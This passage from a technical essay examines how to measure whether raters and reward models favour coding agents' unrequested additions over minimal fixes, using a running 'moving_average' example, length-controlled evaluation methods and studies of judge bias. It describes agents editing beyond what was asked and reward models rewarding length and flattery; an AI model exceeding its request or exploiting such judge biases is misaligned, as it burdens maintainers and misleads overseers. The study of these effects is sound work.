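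The clause also doesn't reliably produce a minimal version. With it, the excess for GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort fell from 0.299 to 0.159, still about twice Claude Opus 4.7's excess without it. The clause hardly changed Opus 4.7's excess, so that model's two outputs would often be too similar to make a useful pair. Stricter wording helps. For Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, the excess was 0.123 with the plain request, 0.074 with the clause and 0.024 with a limit of three changed lines, while the pass rate stayed at about 80%. But these results are for short functions. For patches to whole projects, Goel and colleagues cite work by Luo and colleagues in which prompts asking for minimal changes barely helped.

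Two separately generated outputs differ by chance in names and structure, even with the same model and nearly the same prompt. A labeller still has to check what each one contains. Raters should see both versions next to the plain request, without the preservation clause.

### Checking that both versions work

Two versions are equally correct if they do what the request asks equally well. They can behave differently elsewhere, since an option like `decimals` is supposed to do something new. No single check establishes equal correctness, so it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort.

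**Shared tests.** Both versions are run against the task's tests, the project's existing tests and any tests that came with either patch, except tests of the addition itself. Pooling the tests is worthwhile because each set can catch bugs that another misses. In Goel and colleagues' trial with planted bugs, the benchmark's own tests caught 77% of the bugs, and tests that the agents had added or strengthened caught 23% of the rest. But the agents' tests caught 73% of the bugs in needed code and only 31% of those in unneeded code, so they are weakest on the addition, where the two versions differ.

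Researchers need to check a failed test before discarding a pair, because the output may not have caused the failure. In one of Zhu and colleagues' runs, an overloaded test system killed 112 of 400 test executions, so they ran the tests again.

The test for `moving_average` uses four whole numbers and a window of two. Somebody should also try nearby inputs: fractions, negative numbers, an empty list, and windows that are as long as the list, longer than the list, zero, or negative.

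Differential runs feed the same inputs to both versions and compare the results, so nobody has to work out the right answer in advance. Goel and colleagues had a language model write extra inputs from the bug report and the difference between the versions. The model did not see the existing tests, which it might have imitated. Running the original broken function as well shows which version changed a given behaviour. Programs that use random numbers need the same starting seed in both runs, or they will produce false alarms like those in Mokhova and colleagues' snippets.

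The table below shows the results for `moving_average`. The last column is for a variant of the expanded patch in which the writer set `decimals` to 2 by default instead of leaving rounding off.

| Numbers and window | One-line fix | Expanded patch | Variant that rounds by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8; window 2 | 3, 5, 7 | 3, 5, 7 | 3, 5, 7 |
| 1, 2, 2; window 3 | 1.666… | 1.666… | 1.67 |
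| 2, 4; window 5 | empty list | empty list | empty list |
| 2, 4, 6, 8; window 0 | division error | clear error message | clear error message |
| 2, 4, 6, 8; window −1 | −12 and five zeros | clear error message | clear error message |

A programmer who knows the project reviews both versions and the list of differences, and decides whether any difference affects what the user asked for. The reviewer should also run the code, because Zhuo and colleagues cite several studies in which people misjudged correctness from reading alone. Tests can't replace this review. Goel and colleagues cite a study in which maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed a benchmark's tests. The reviewer shouldn't also be a rater, because they have seen the answers.

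### When the versions behave differently

All three versions in the table pass the original test because its averages are whole numbers. But the variant that rounds by default is worse at the requested job, since the user asked for the missing average and would get approximations everywhere. Making rounding optional and off by default repairs the pair, which then has to go through all the checks again. If a writer can't remove such a fault without removing the addition, the pair has to be discarded.

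The window check is harder to judge, because its effect depends on the rest of the project. Suppose another file contains this:

```python
try:
    trend = moving_average(prices, days)
except ZeroDivisionError:
    trend = []
```

With the one-line fix, a window of zero causes a division error, the program catches it, and the user sees an empty chart. The expanded patch instead raises a `ValueError` that nothing catches, so the program stops. Every test of `moving_average` still passes, but the two patches aren't equally correct in this project. A rater who chose the expanded one without seeing the other file wouldn't know that it breaks the program. Dropping the check and keeping `decimals` would make the pair usable.

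If nothing in the project relies on the old error, the pair can stay, but its results belong in a separate group. A rater may prefer the patch with the check because it handles bad input better, which is a real difference in the function's behavior. Averaging these pairs with those that add only `decimals` would make it unclear whether raters like extra features or extra safety.

Unneeded code usually changes behaviour, so discarding every pair whose two versions behave differently would be simpler but would leave very few pairs that resemble real over-editing. The study should report how many pairs it discarded for each kind of addition, since pairs with added defensive checks are likely to be discarded more often than pairs with added documentation.

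Large repairs by models need particular care. GPT-5.5 judged that 35% of the 530 changed the function's outputs or side effects, even though they passed the tests. In one case, the original function wrote its measurements of processor use to a file one record per line, and the repair wrote them all as a single list, which could break a program that reads the file line by line. GPT-5.5 gave the same label to 18% of small repairs (those with an excess above zero but no more than 0.1). These percentages are rough, because five models that independently labelled a sample agreed only moderately on this category (a kappa of 0.40).

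### Developers' judgments of working code

No published experiment appears to isolate people's overall preference for unrequested features, but Zhu and colleagues come closest to holding correctness equal. To test whether their distance measure matched human judgment, they showed three developers, each with five to ten years of experience, the same 100 pairs of patches. Both patches in a pair repaired the same broken function and passed all the tests. The researchers hid the models' names and the scores, and balanced which patch came first. For each pair, the developers said which patch was easier to review and understand, and which more faithfully preserved the original.

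Among pairs where a majority of the three developers preferred one patch, the majority chose the patch with the smaller excess in 94.8% of cases for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness. They chose the patch with less added complexity less often, in 72.7% and 69.2% of cases respectively. All three developers agreed on 77 of the 100 pairs for ease of review and on 89 for faithfulness.

The faithfulness result is close to true by definition, because a patch that changes less preserves more. The result on ease of review is more informative, and it suggests that experienced developers notice when extra code makes a patch harder to review. But nobody asked them which patch they would rather have. The three developers were volunteers from outside the research group who knew the authors personally. They may have known or guessed what the authors hoped to find, and hiding the models' names doesn't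 prevent that.

The pairs were natural outputs, so a larger patch wasn't always the smaller one plus extras. In a separate audit, one annotator examined 100 passing repairs with a high excess, without knowing which model had written them. The annotator found unnecessary edits in 79, classed 17 as valid alternative fixes, and marked 4 as unclear. Unnecessary edits were therefore in 82.3% of the 96 clear cases (95% confidence interval 73.5% to 88.6%). If a study used large repairs like these as its expanded versions, about one in six would be a different solution to the problem. With a single annotator, there is no way to tell how far another person would have agreed.

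Mehralian and colleagues did ask for an overall preference. Their developers received no guidance on what to value and could answer "no preference". Five tasks appeared twice, and the researchers excluded anyone whose choices were inconsistent. But the paper reports the instructions that developers wrote, not how often they preferred the longer solution. Some developers asked for more comments or more functions, while others asked for fewer comments or for folding small functions back into the main code. Competition puzzles are also poorly suited to testing whether raters prefer defensive checks, because they usually guarantee valid input.

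Mokhova and colleagues asked 73 programmers which of two snippets they would most likely choose in their daily work. In 706 of the pairs, one snippet was a single block of code and the other split the same job into functions, much as an unrequested refactor would. However, raters saw a label showing which snippet was more modular. The snippets were also complete solutions to small problems, with no existing code to leave alone, so raters had no reason to see the extra structure as unrequested.

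## Separating additions from length and polish

A rater may choose the expanded `moving_average` patch because they want the rounding option, or because the function is longer and looks more finished. The expanded function has eight lines, compared with three after the one-line fix, and its error message and named setting make it look more polished. Most additions bring similar differences in length and polish, and an agent that has done more usually writes a longer summary of its work.

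Length is partly a consequence of the addition, so adjusting for length can also remove some of the preference for the addition itself. Suppose raters choose the expanded patch over the one-line fix 64% of the time, and a statistical adjustment for length lowers the figure to 55%. The 55% estimates how often raters would choose an expanded patch that was no longer than the one-line fix, but nobody could write such a patch. Some of the votes that the adjustment removed may have come from raters who wanted the extra functions and accepted the extra lines they required.

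The 64% is the figure to use for predicting what training on these choices will teach, since a trained model's additions will also add lines. Separating the causes helps developers choose a remedy. If raters mostly reward length, developers can penalise it, but if raters reward the added functions themselves, a length penalty might only teach the model to write its extras more compactly.

### Adjusting for length by regression

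People who evaluate chat systems ran into this problem early and tried to solve it with regression. The best-known example is Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues published in 2024. In AlpacaEval, a model judge compares a system's answers with those of a baseline system. According to *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the length-controlled version uses a regression to predict the judge's verdict from the two systems' abilities, the difference in length between their answers and the difficulty of the instruction. The effect of length levels off, so each additional hundred words counts for less. The adjusted score is the win rate the regression predicts when the length term is zero. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that this adjustment raised AlpacaEval's agreement with human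 votes on Arena, a site where people compare anonymous systems, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Arena introduced its own "style control" in the same year. It adds style terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big).$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two systems, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between their answers on style feature $f$, and $\gamma_f$ is the weight of that feature. The features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. The adjusted ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025 (*RSI Arena*, 2026). Researchers still use the approach for automatic benchmarks too. For example, *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses the length adjustment built into Arena-Hard-v2.

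Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested the method on 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a comparison site backed by the French government. They warn that a longer answer may be more complete, so controlling for length can remove real information about quality. Style features also overlap. Tested alone, a one-standard-deviation difference in headers went with 22.3% higher odds of winning. With four other formatting features in the model, that fell to 9.1%. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 systems by at least ten places in the ranking, but comparisons with outside benchmarks didn't show that the new ranking measured capability any better.

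That is compatible with the AlpacaEval result. Adjusting a model judge for length brought its ratings closer to human votes, which suggests that length raised the judge's ratings more than people's. The result can't show whether people are mistaken to prefer longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) has the same limitation for medical answers. Among answers to the same question, doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, but a longer medical answer may also contain a warning that the shorter one lacks.

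Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, came closer to separating additions from length because they gave each its own term. They measured length in characters, and "unique content" as the share of one answer that the other doesn't cover. In 12,249 comparisons of scientific answers from the SciArena dataset, one standard deviation more unique content raised an answer's chance of winning by 4.2 percentage points, and length made no clear difference. In 169 comparisons from another dataset, ResearchQA, length raised the chance by 21.4 points and unique content made no clear difference. The datasets differ in their raters, the systems compared and how votes were collected, and any of these could explain the reversal. Arena's length weight also varies, with a published value of 0.249 from 2024 and estimates in *RSI Arena* of 0.169 from one set of votes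 and 0.394 from another. I wouldn't borrow a length correction from any of these sources for a study of code patches.

Regression can also estimate the effect of a single feature with length held fixed, as *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) does for features of chat answers. But it can't separate the effect of additions from that of length if length rises in proportion to the number of additions. For example, if the expanded versions have one, two or three additions of three lines each, a model in which each addition adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning and length has no effect fits the choices exactly as well as a model in which each line adds 0.1 and additions have no effect beyond their length. More votes won't distinguish the two models, but comparing the minimal version with versions that are three, six or nine lines longer and have no additions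 can. The first model predicts that the longer version will win 50% of comparisons at each length, and the second predicts 57%, 65% and 71%.

Real additions vary in how many lines they need, which makes it a little easier for a regression to separate the effect of an addition from the effect of its length. But short and long additions usually differ in kind too, such as an optional setting and a block of input validation. Regression is better suited to adjusting for small differences in length that the writers of the pairs couldn't remove.

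### Five versions of the same fix

A study can build the comparisons it needs instead. For each task, it prepares five versions, each consisting of a patch and a *report*, the message that an agent leaves for the user when it finishes. For `moving_average` they could look like this:

| Version | Function | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | the one-line fix; 3 lines | Fixed the missing last average; the loop had been stopping one position too early. |
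| Longer control | the same results, spelled out; 8 lines | The same sentence, then: With values 2, 4, 6, 8 and a window of two, it returned 3 and 5 before and now returns 3, 5 and 7. |
| Polished control | the one-line fix with a comment and a clearer variable name; 4 lines | The minimal version's sentence, with "Fixed" in bold |
| Expanded | the fix, the window check and `decimals`; 8 lines | The minimal version's sentence, then: Also added a check that rejects a window below 1 with a clear error message, and an optional `decimals` setting that rounds the averages. |
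| Expanded, short report | the same 8 lines as the expanded version | Fixed the missing last average; also added a window check and a `decimals` option. |

The two long reports have 38 words each, and the three short ones have 14. The code of the longer control is:

```python
def moving_average(values, window):
    averages = []
    last_start = len(values) - window
    for i in range(last_start + 1):
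        run = values[i:i + window]
        total = sum(run)
        averages.append(total / window)
    return averages
```

It behaves like the one-line fix even when the window is zero or negative. The polished control changes less:

```python
def moving_average(values, window):
    # One average for each run of `window` neighbouring values.
    return [sum(values[start:start + window]) / window
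            for start in range(len(values) - window + 1)]
```

Neither control isolates its target perfectly. Spelling the calculation out restructures working code, which a strict reviewer would call an unrequested refactor. Lengthening the function with comments would leave the code unchanged, but comments are part of polish. For some tasks, the study can include both kinds of longer control. If raters treat the two alike, the choice between them matters less for the other tasks.

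Five versions allow ten pairings, of which these are the most useful:

- Expanded against minimal gives the total effect of the additions, including the length and finish that come with them.
- Longer control against minimal gives the effect of length alone.
- Expanded against longer control gives the effect of the additions when length is equal.
- Polished control against minimal gives the effect of polish.
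- Expanded against expanded with the short report gives the effect of the longer report.

A *factorial design* would combine every level of every factor. With additions, length, polish and report each present or absent, that makes 16 versions, but some can't exist, such as an expanded function as short as the minimal one. If there is money for one more version, the best choice is the one-line fix with the 38-word report from the longer control. It shows how much of the longer control's effect comes from the report rather than the code, and whether a longer report helps a small patch as much as a large one.

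### The report as a separate factor

A busy rater may read the agent's report and only skim the code. The expanded version can then win because its report lists three achievements and the minimal version's lists one. If so, developers should look at how agents describe their work before changing how much work agents do. Developers and model judges may also prefer explanations of different lengths, so one group could like a report that the other dislikes.

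The short report for the expanded version still names both additions. Leaving them out would test whether raters notice extra code without being told about it, rather than whether they prefer it.

Experiments on citations suggest that the material around an answer can change a verdict even when the answer stays the same. Hou and colleagues took the 169 pairs from ResearchQA and altered the reference list of one answer in each pair, leaving its text untouched. When they replaced publication years with wrong ones or scrambled the words in titles, four model judges preferred the altered answer less often, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses between references had a smaller effect, of 2.0 to 4.0 points. But a wrong year is a real defect, so the judges had a good reason to mark the answer down, whereas choosing a patch for its longer report would be harder to defend.

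### Checking that the effects add up

Suppose the study produces these preference rates, which are invented for illustration:

- Raters choose the expanded version over the minimal one 64% of the time.
- They choose the longer control over the minimal version 56% of the time.
- They choose the expanded version over the longer control 57% of the time.

The first two rates predict the third if each version has a single score, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In log-odds, the expanded version scores 0.575 above the minimal one, and the longer control scores 0.241 above it. The difference between the two larger versions should therefore be

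$$0.575 - 0.241 = 0.334, \qquad \sigma(0.334) \approx 0.58.$$

The result of 57% agrees with the prediction of 58%, since the margin of error with 200 decided comparisons is about 7 points either way. On this reading, length accounts for about two fifths of the total effect in log-odds (0.241 out of 0.575), and the additions account for the rest.

Subtracting percentages would have given the same answer here, but only because all the rates are close to 50%. If the first two rates were 90% and 80%, subtraction would give the expanded version a 60% win rate against the control, while the log-odds calculation would give 69%.

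A clear mismatch would mean that one score per version isn't enough. If the expanded version beat the longer control 75% of the time, raters might recognise padding only when they see it next to eight lines that do something. If it won 50% of the time, they might compare the two larger patches on something, such as readability, that mattered less when either was compared with the one-line fix.

A mismatch can also arise when each rater consistently follows a fixed ranking of the three versions but the rankings differ between raters. Rates of 64% and 56% for the first two comparisons are then compatible with anything from 8% to 100% for the third, between the expanded version and the longer control. At the low end, 56% of raters rank the versions, from best to worst, as longer control, expanded, minimal; 36% rank them as minimal, longer control, expanded; and only 8% put the expanded version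 above the control. Splitting the total effect into shares would make no sense in such a group. The 57% from the direct comparison would still be a sound result, because it doesn't depend on the effects adding up. The study should therefore run that comparison rather than rely on the prediction, although the analysis also includes fitting a model to all the comparisons together.

### When the longer answer loses

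I set the invented rate for the longer control above 50%, but real raters may dislike padding. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested this with prose answers. The researchers had GPT-4o answer questions from Arena users, then told it to make each answer longer "but change *nothing* else", and finally to shorten the longer version. Raters compared the two rewritten answers and never saw the original. Rewriting also changes a text in other ways, so comparing against the original would have mixed those changes with the effect of length. For the same reason, if a model writes the longer control for a coding task, the same model should write the minimal version.

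The researchers built similar pairs for list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The vagueness questions needed specialist knowledge, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves. Four reward models and three model judges also evaluated the pairs.

Two measures summarise the results. Let $\Delta s_i$ be a reward model's score for the altered answer in pair $i$ minus its score for the other answer, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most people preferred the altered answer and 0 if not. The bracket $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Then

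$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\big|.$$

Skew is how often the altered answer is preferred. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the model and the human majority disagree. A model can match the human skew and still be miscalibrated. For flattery, the reward models' skew was close to the human one, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs because the models and people preferred different flattering answers.

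The reward models preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. The gap was similar for jargon, at 47.5% for the reward models and 20.9% for people, and smallest for list formatting. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. When the researchers trained the reward models on extra pairs in which a wordy, jargon-heavy or vague answer lost, the models' preference for the longer answer fell to 45.2%, with little change in general performance. A reward model's preference for length therefore seems fairly easy to reduce once someone has measured it.

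The human figure for length, 33.7%, represents 30 of the 89 pairs that remained after the researchers removed ties and split votes. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 24% to 44%. The raters also had to justify each choice in writing, which may have made them more critical of padding than ordinary users are.

The longer answers also differed in more than length. In the paper's example, the short answer to a question about exercise mentions the heart, muscles and stress. The longer one adds "at least 30 minutes daily" and a claim about cortisol, and it replaces "cardiovascular health" with "cardiovascular system functionality". Raters may have disliked the wording more than the length. Model-written controls therefore need the same line-by-line check as the expanded versions.

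If people feel the same way about padded code, a raw preference rate will understate how much they like additions. If the expanded version again beats the minimal version 64% of the time (an invented figure), but the longer control beats it only 33.7% of the time, the expanded version should beat the longer control in about 78% of comparisons, and raters would be choosing it despite its length.

### Different kinds of padding

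How well the longer control works depends on its filler, as a study of speech shows. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models that listen to two recordings and pick the better one. They used 149 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one concise and one richer. One concise sentence is "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide." The richer version says that the name has been used for a number of other settlements around the world. A speech synthesiser read both in the same voice. The researchers also lengthened the concise recording, either by adding silence until it was as long as the richer one or by repeating the speech.

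Averaged over five judges, with ties counting as half a win, the richer recording beat the concise one 71% of the time. The recording with added silence beat the concise one 41% of the time, and the one with repeated speech 46%. When silence made the durations equal, the richer recording still won 70% of the time, so the judges' preference came from its added content rather than its length.

The richer sentences say nothing new, so they resemble the longer control more than the expanded version. A control that repeats itself might lose to the minimal version when one with varied wording would win, so the estimated effect of the additions could depend on which control the study used. The longer report for `moving_average` therefore gives an example of the fix instead of stating it twice. The example makes the report more useful, which slightly biases the comparison in the control's favour,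 but an agent might plausibly include one.

We can also use the published rates to check whether the effects are additive. For each judge, we apply the earlier log-odds calculation to the first two columns below to predict how often the richer recording should beat the padded one.

| Judge | Richer beats concise | Padded beats concise | Predicted: richer beats padded | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
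| UniSRM | 84.6% | 8.2% | 98% | 95.4% |
| SpeechJudge-GRM | 57.0% | 52.7% | 54% | 56.7% |
| SQ-LLM | 75.5% | 42.4% | 81% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4% | 50.7% | 66% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.1% | 50.2% | 70% | 66.1% |

Four of the predictions are within five points of the result. The prediction for Gemini 2.5 Pro is off by more than eleven, and position may be part of the reason. The model chose the second recording in 71.8% of trials in this experiment. Each pair ran in both orders, so verdicts based only on position average out to 50%. If position decided more of the comparisons with padding, the observed rate would move toward 50% for reasons unrelated to the recordings. The 70% average also hides differences between models. UniSRM strongly penalized silence, so its 95.4% partly reflects that penalty rather than a preference for the richer sentence.

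Fifteen human listeners showed little preference. In 134 judgments on 18 of the pairs, they chose the richer recording 54.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.4% to 62.7%). They compared it with the plain concise recording, for which the corresponding figure for the judges is 71%. There is no human result for recordings of equal duration. The listeners were also rating how natural the speech sounded, which has little to do with whether somebody wants an extra function.

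The judges' explanations would not have revealed any of this. The researchers checked three judges' comments for this effect, and none of the three mentioned length in more than 3% of their comments. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro not to let length influence its verdict changed its preference for the richer recording from 70.1% to 69.5%.

### More information at the same length

Extra information is closer to an unrequested feature than extra wording is. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that judge answers to questions about images. It defines informativeness as "how richly an answer goes beyond a minimal reply", for instance by adding facts or examples. GPT-4o, which did not see the image, decided which answer in each pair was more informative.

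The researchers divided existing pairs of answers into those where people preferred the more informative answer and those where they preferred the less informative one. *Informativeness bias* is a judge's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second, counting the human choice as correct. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the second, a bias of 59.0 points. Dividing the same pairs by length instead gave a bias of 32.9 points.

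They then kept only pairs whose answers were almost equally long. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, though some of the fall could come from the change in which questions were left. Across four judges and two benchmarks, the bias after this step was between 26.0 and 45.5 points, so a large part of it doesn't depend on length. The paper also calls informativeness the root cause of length bias, but the data don't establish that.

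The results also provide little evidence about preferences between equally correct outputs. When people preferred the less informative answer, the other one was often wrong, such as by naming a park when the image didn't show the name. The bias therefore measures how readily extra information makes a judge overlook an error. Because the human choices define the right answer, people have a bias of zero by construction, and the study can't show whether they like extra information too. The judges also had instructions, like those in the MT-Bench prompt, to consider depth and level of detail. In the `moving_average` comparison, the expanded patch and the longer control both return the right averages and have eight lines, so a judge that chooses the expanded patch isn't overlooking an error in the requested fix or rewarding a higher line count.

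## Choosing the question and what raters see

Changing the question can reverse which of the same two `moving_average` patches raters prefer more often. The preference rate can also depend on whether raters see the patches together, whether they have worked with the code, and what else is on the screen.

### Four questions about one pair

A programmer who maintains a charting library might call the expanded patch better than the one-line fix because its error message would have saved her an afternoon last month. But she would *merge* only the one-line fix (accept it into the project's shared code), since `decimals` would commit her to documenting and supporting a new option. She might also find the one-line fix easier to review and closer to the request. A study would therefore count her as preferring additions if it asked which patch is better, but as preferring the minimal version if it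 asked which she would merge.

| Question to the rater | What the answer measures | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Here are two responses to the user's request. Which is better? | overall preference, by whatever standard the rater brings | as the main question, because it is the closest to what raters answer for preference data |
| You maintain this project. Would you merge only patch A, only patch B, either one, or neither? | willingness to take responsibility for the code | with raters who maintain shared code |
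| Which patch would take you less effort to review? | expected cost of checking | after the main question, to help explain the choice |
| Which patch keeps more closely to what the user asked for? | whether the rater sees the additions as going beyond the request | after the main question, as a check |

The merge question needs four answers (only the first patch, only the second, either, or neither) because raters decide whether they would merge each patch separately. A rater might be happy to merge either one, and forcing them to pick would turn the question back into which patch is better.

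The last question avoids the more natural wording, "Which patch follows the request better?", because "better" is ambiguous when both patches restore the missing 7. Some raters would take it to mean "with fewer extras" and others "more thoroughly", so they would give opposite answers even though they agreed about the code.

The developers in Zhu and colleagues' study nearly always found the smaller patch easier to review. Even so, raters may accept the extra reviewing a larger patch needs if it includes a feature they want.

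*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that raters agreed more about particular qualities than about which answer they preferred, in a small study of chat answers. Seven people compared pairs of answers in 23 cases and said which they preferred and which had more of certain qualities, such as conciseness or warmth. In the 21 cases where language models had disagreed about the winner, two raters picked the same winner 57.6% of the time but agreed about the qualities 92.8% of the time.

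The 92.8% figure probably overstates how much people agree about less obvious qualities. The study covered only two or three qualities per case, often ones on which the model judges agreed almost completely. The models agreed much less on harder questions. For example, when two of them had chosen different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. Judging whether an extra check goes beyond the request may be similarly hard.

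One case comes close to an unrequested addition. A user mentioned that they were going to see *Batman Begins* the next day. One answer gave the film's cast, plot and reception, while the other contained good wishes and a question about their plans for other films. All seven raters found the first answer more informative and the second warmer. Five preferred the warm answer, one preferred the informative one, and one abstained. Of the 21 language models, 12 chose the informative answer and 9 chose the warm one. The user hadn't requested anything, though, so neither answer is a minimal version.

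Cao and colleagues model a judge's choice as a weighted sum of its judgments about particular qualities. They fitted the model to language models, but it also shows how people could agree about the patches and still choose differently. Let $d_k$ be +1 if a rater finds more of quality $k$ in the expanded patch and −1 if they find more of it in the minimal one, and let $w_k$ be the importance of that quality to the rater. Leaving out a constant for any general leaning, the model becomes

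$$P(\text{expanded}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k d_k\Big).$$

Suppose two raters agree that the expanded patch handles bad input better (+1) and is harder to review (−1 for ease of review). The first rater gives these qualities weights of 1.0 and 0.5, so has log-odds of 0.5 and chooses the expanded patch 62% of the time. The second rater has the weights swapped, so has log-odds of −0.5 and chooses it 38% of the time.

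### One patch at a time or both together

Raters who produce preference data usually see both outputs at once, but the person who asked for a fix usually sees only one. *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) showed that this difference can reverse a ranking. In one experiment, 104 students imagined shopping for dinnerware in a clearance sale at a shop where sets normally cost $30 to $60. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. Some students saw one set and others saw both, and they all named the most they would pay.

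| What students saw | 24 pieces, all intact | 40 pieces, 31 intact |
|---|---|---|
| One set only | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Both sets | $29.70 | $32.03 |

Hsee's explanation is that people judging a single object rely on whatever is easy to evaluate. Few students know what 31 pieces of dinnerware are worth, but anyone can see that some of the set is broken. Students who saw both sets could tell that the larger one contained everything in the smaller one plus seven more usable pieces.

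The nearest equivalent in code is an addition with a visible flaw, such as a misspelled error message in the window check. A rater who sees only that patch may mark the whole patch down as careless, while one who sees both patches can tell that the requested fix is identical and may forgive the spelling.

If the addition has no such flaw, side-by-side comparison could help or hurt it. Next to the expanded patch, the one-line fix may seem to lack a window check that raters who saw the fix alone wouldn't have expected, which would favour the addition. But raters who see only the expanded patch may not realise that one changed line would have been enough. Seeing both patches would show them this and count against the addition.

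Hsee's result also depends on the larger set being strictly better, which an expanded patch isn't, because someone has to maintain the extra code. His participants were students imagining a purchase. He ran similar experiments with portions of ice cream, and expected people in the ice cream business to be less easily misled because they know what a given amount is worth. He didn't test this, but experienced programmers may likewise be able to judge a patch without seeing another beside it.

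Hsee argues that a company testing two versions of a software application can better tell which is objectively superior by comparing them side by side, but that separate ratings often predict satisfaction better, because people normally use one version without thinking about the other. This experiment should use side-by-side choice as its main measurement, since it resembles the data used to train reward models. A separate group of raters who each see one patch would show whether those choices predict what users like when they receive a single output.

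Comparing the two groups takes care because a choice doesn't show how strongly someone feels. Suppose 64% of people would rate the expanded patch 5 out of 7 and the minimal one 4, and the other 36% would rate them 2 and 6. If everyone sees both patches, 64% will choose the expanded one. But if each person rates only one patch, the expanded patch averages 3.9 and the minimal one 4.7. The ranking reverses even though nobody has changed their mind. Hsee avoided this problem by asking for prices in both conditions. Raters who see both patches should therefore also rate each one, on the same scale as those who see only one.

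### Before and after use

Raters usually judge a patch before they have had to use or maintain it. Debora Thompson, Rebecca Hamilton and Roland Rust studied the effects of judging consumer products before using them in a 2005 paper on *feature fatigue*, the frustration people feel with a product that does too much. CBS News' *Feature Fatigue Hits Gadget Users* reports that they ran three studies with groups of 130 to 190 undergraduates, using digital video and audio players with different numbers of features.

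A reader's summary of *Feature Fatigue* on AcaWiki describes the paper's studies. In Study 1, participants expected players with more features to be more capable but harder to use, and still tended to choose them. In Study 2, participants customised a player by selecting its features, and again associated extra features with more difficult use. In Study 3, people evaluated players with few, some or many features before and after using them. Ease of use mattered more to them afterwards, and capability mattered less.

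*Feature Fatigue Research Proves Simpler Products Are Better* (2006), a press release from the Robert H. Smith School of Business, reports that 66% preferred the model with the most features before use, while 56% preferred a simpler one after trying a virtual player on a computer. The press release presents these as results from two studies, so they don't show how many individuals changed their minds. The model with the most features may still have been the most popular single choice after use, at 44%, if the 56% were divided between two simpler models.

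Expertise made less difference than the researchers had expected. According to AcaWiki, participants in Study 1 favoured players with more features regardless of expertise, and both experts and novices could experience feature fatigue. Human Factors International, a design consultancy, adds that novices expected more trouble using the extra features than experts did, but wanted them anyway. However, all of these participants were students, and the experts were students who knew gadgets well rather than people who had maintained software for ten years.

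Study 1 suggests that people foresee the difficulty of using a product they haven't tried but give it too little weight. *Defeating Feature Fatigue*, CBS News' summary of the researchers' later business article, makes the stronger claim that people judge such products only on features, without considering ease of use. Asking raters to predict how much trouble `decimals` will cause is therefore a poor substitute for having them work with it.

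The comparison with gadgets goes only so far. Extra buttons on a player get in every user's way, but `decimals` is off by default, and people who call the function can ignore it. The burden falls mainly on whoever has to change the code later. A second measurement for this experiment could work like this:

1. Raters see both patches and choose, as in the main study.
2. Chance assigns each rater to work with the minimal version, work with the expanded version, or do no further work.
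3. A few days later, raters in the two working groups carry out a new request on their version. The study records how long they take, whether the result is correct, and whether they use, keep or delete the additions.
4. Everyone sees both original patches again and answers the same question as before.

The group that does no work is there because people may change their answers simply on a second look.

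The choice of new request can decide which version does better. Suppose the request is for `moving_average` to skip missing values and return `None` (Python's marker for "no value") when a whole run is missing. The expanded version will then crash when `decimals` is in use, because Python can't round `None`, and the programmer has to notice and handle this. The one-line version doesn't have this problem. But if the request is to show averages to two decimal places, the expanded version already has the option and the one-line version needs new code. Researchers who choose the request after seeing the additions can therefore produce whichever result they like. They should take the new requests from the project's real history, or have someone who hasn't seen either patch write them.

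If raters who worked with the expanded version switch to the minimal one more often than raters who did no work, the first group probably underestimated the burden of the additions when they first chose. That would be evidence that they chose wrongly by their own later standard, and the original preference rate can't provide that evidence. It wouldn't show that the additions are bad for everyone, because those raters experienced only the burden of one or two changes, and the benefit of a window check might come a year later.

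If raters don't switch, that doesn't prove the additions were worthwhile. Knowledge at Wharton describes experiments in which Meyer and colleagues trained about 150 business undergraduates to play an arcade-style game for cash. *Prior Valuation Bias* (2022), from the same line of work, reports that players paid more for a version with extra controls than they could reasonably hope to earn back. They soon stopped using the controls and earned less than players who had chosen not to upgrade. Yet *The Enhancement Bias in Consumer Decisions* reports that few people accepted money to trade down to a more efficient device. Raters may similarly keep saying they prefer an option they never use, so the study should record what they do with the additions as well as what they say.

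### What to put on the screen

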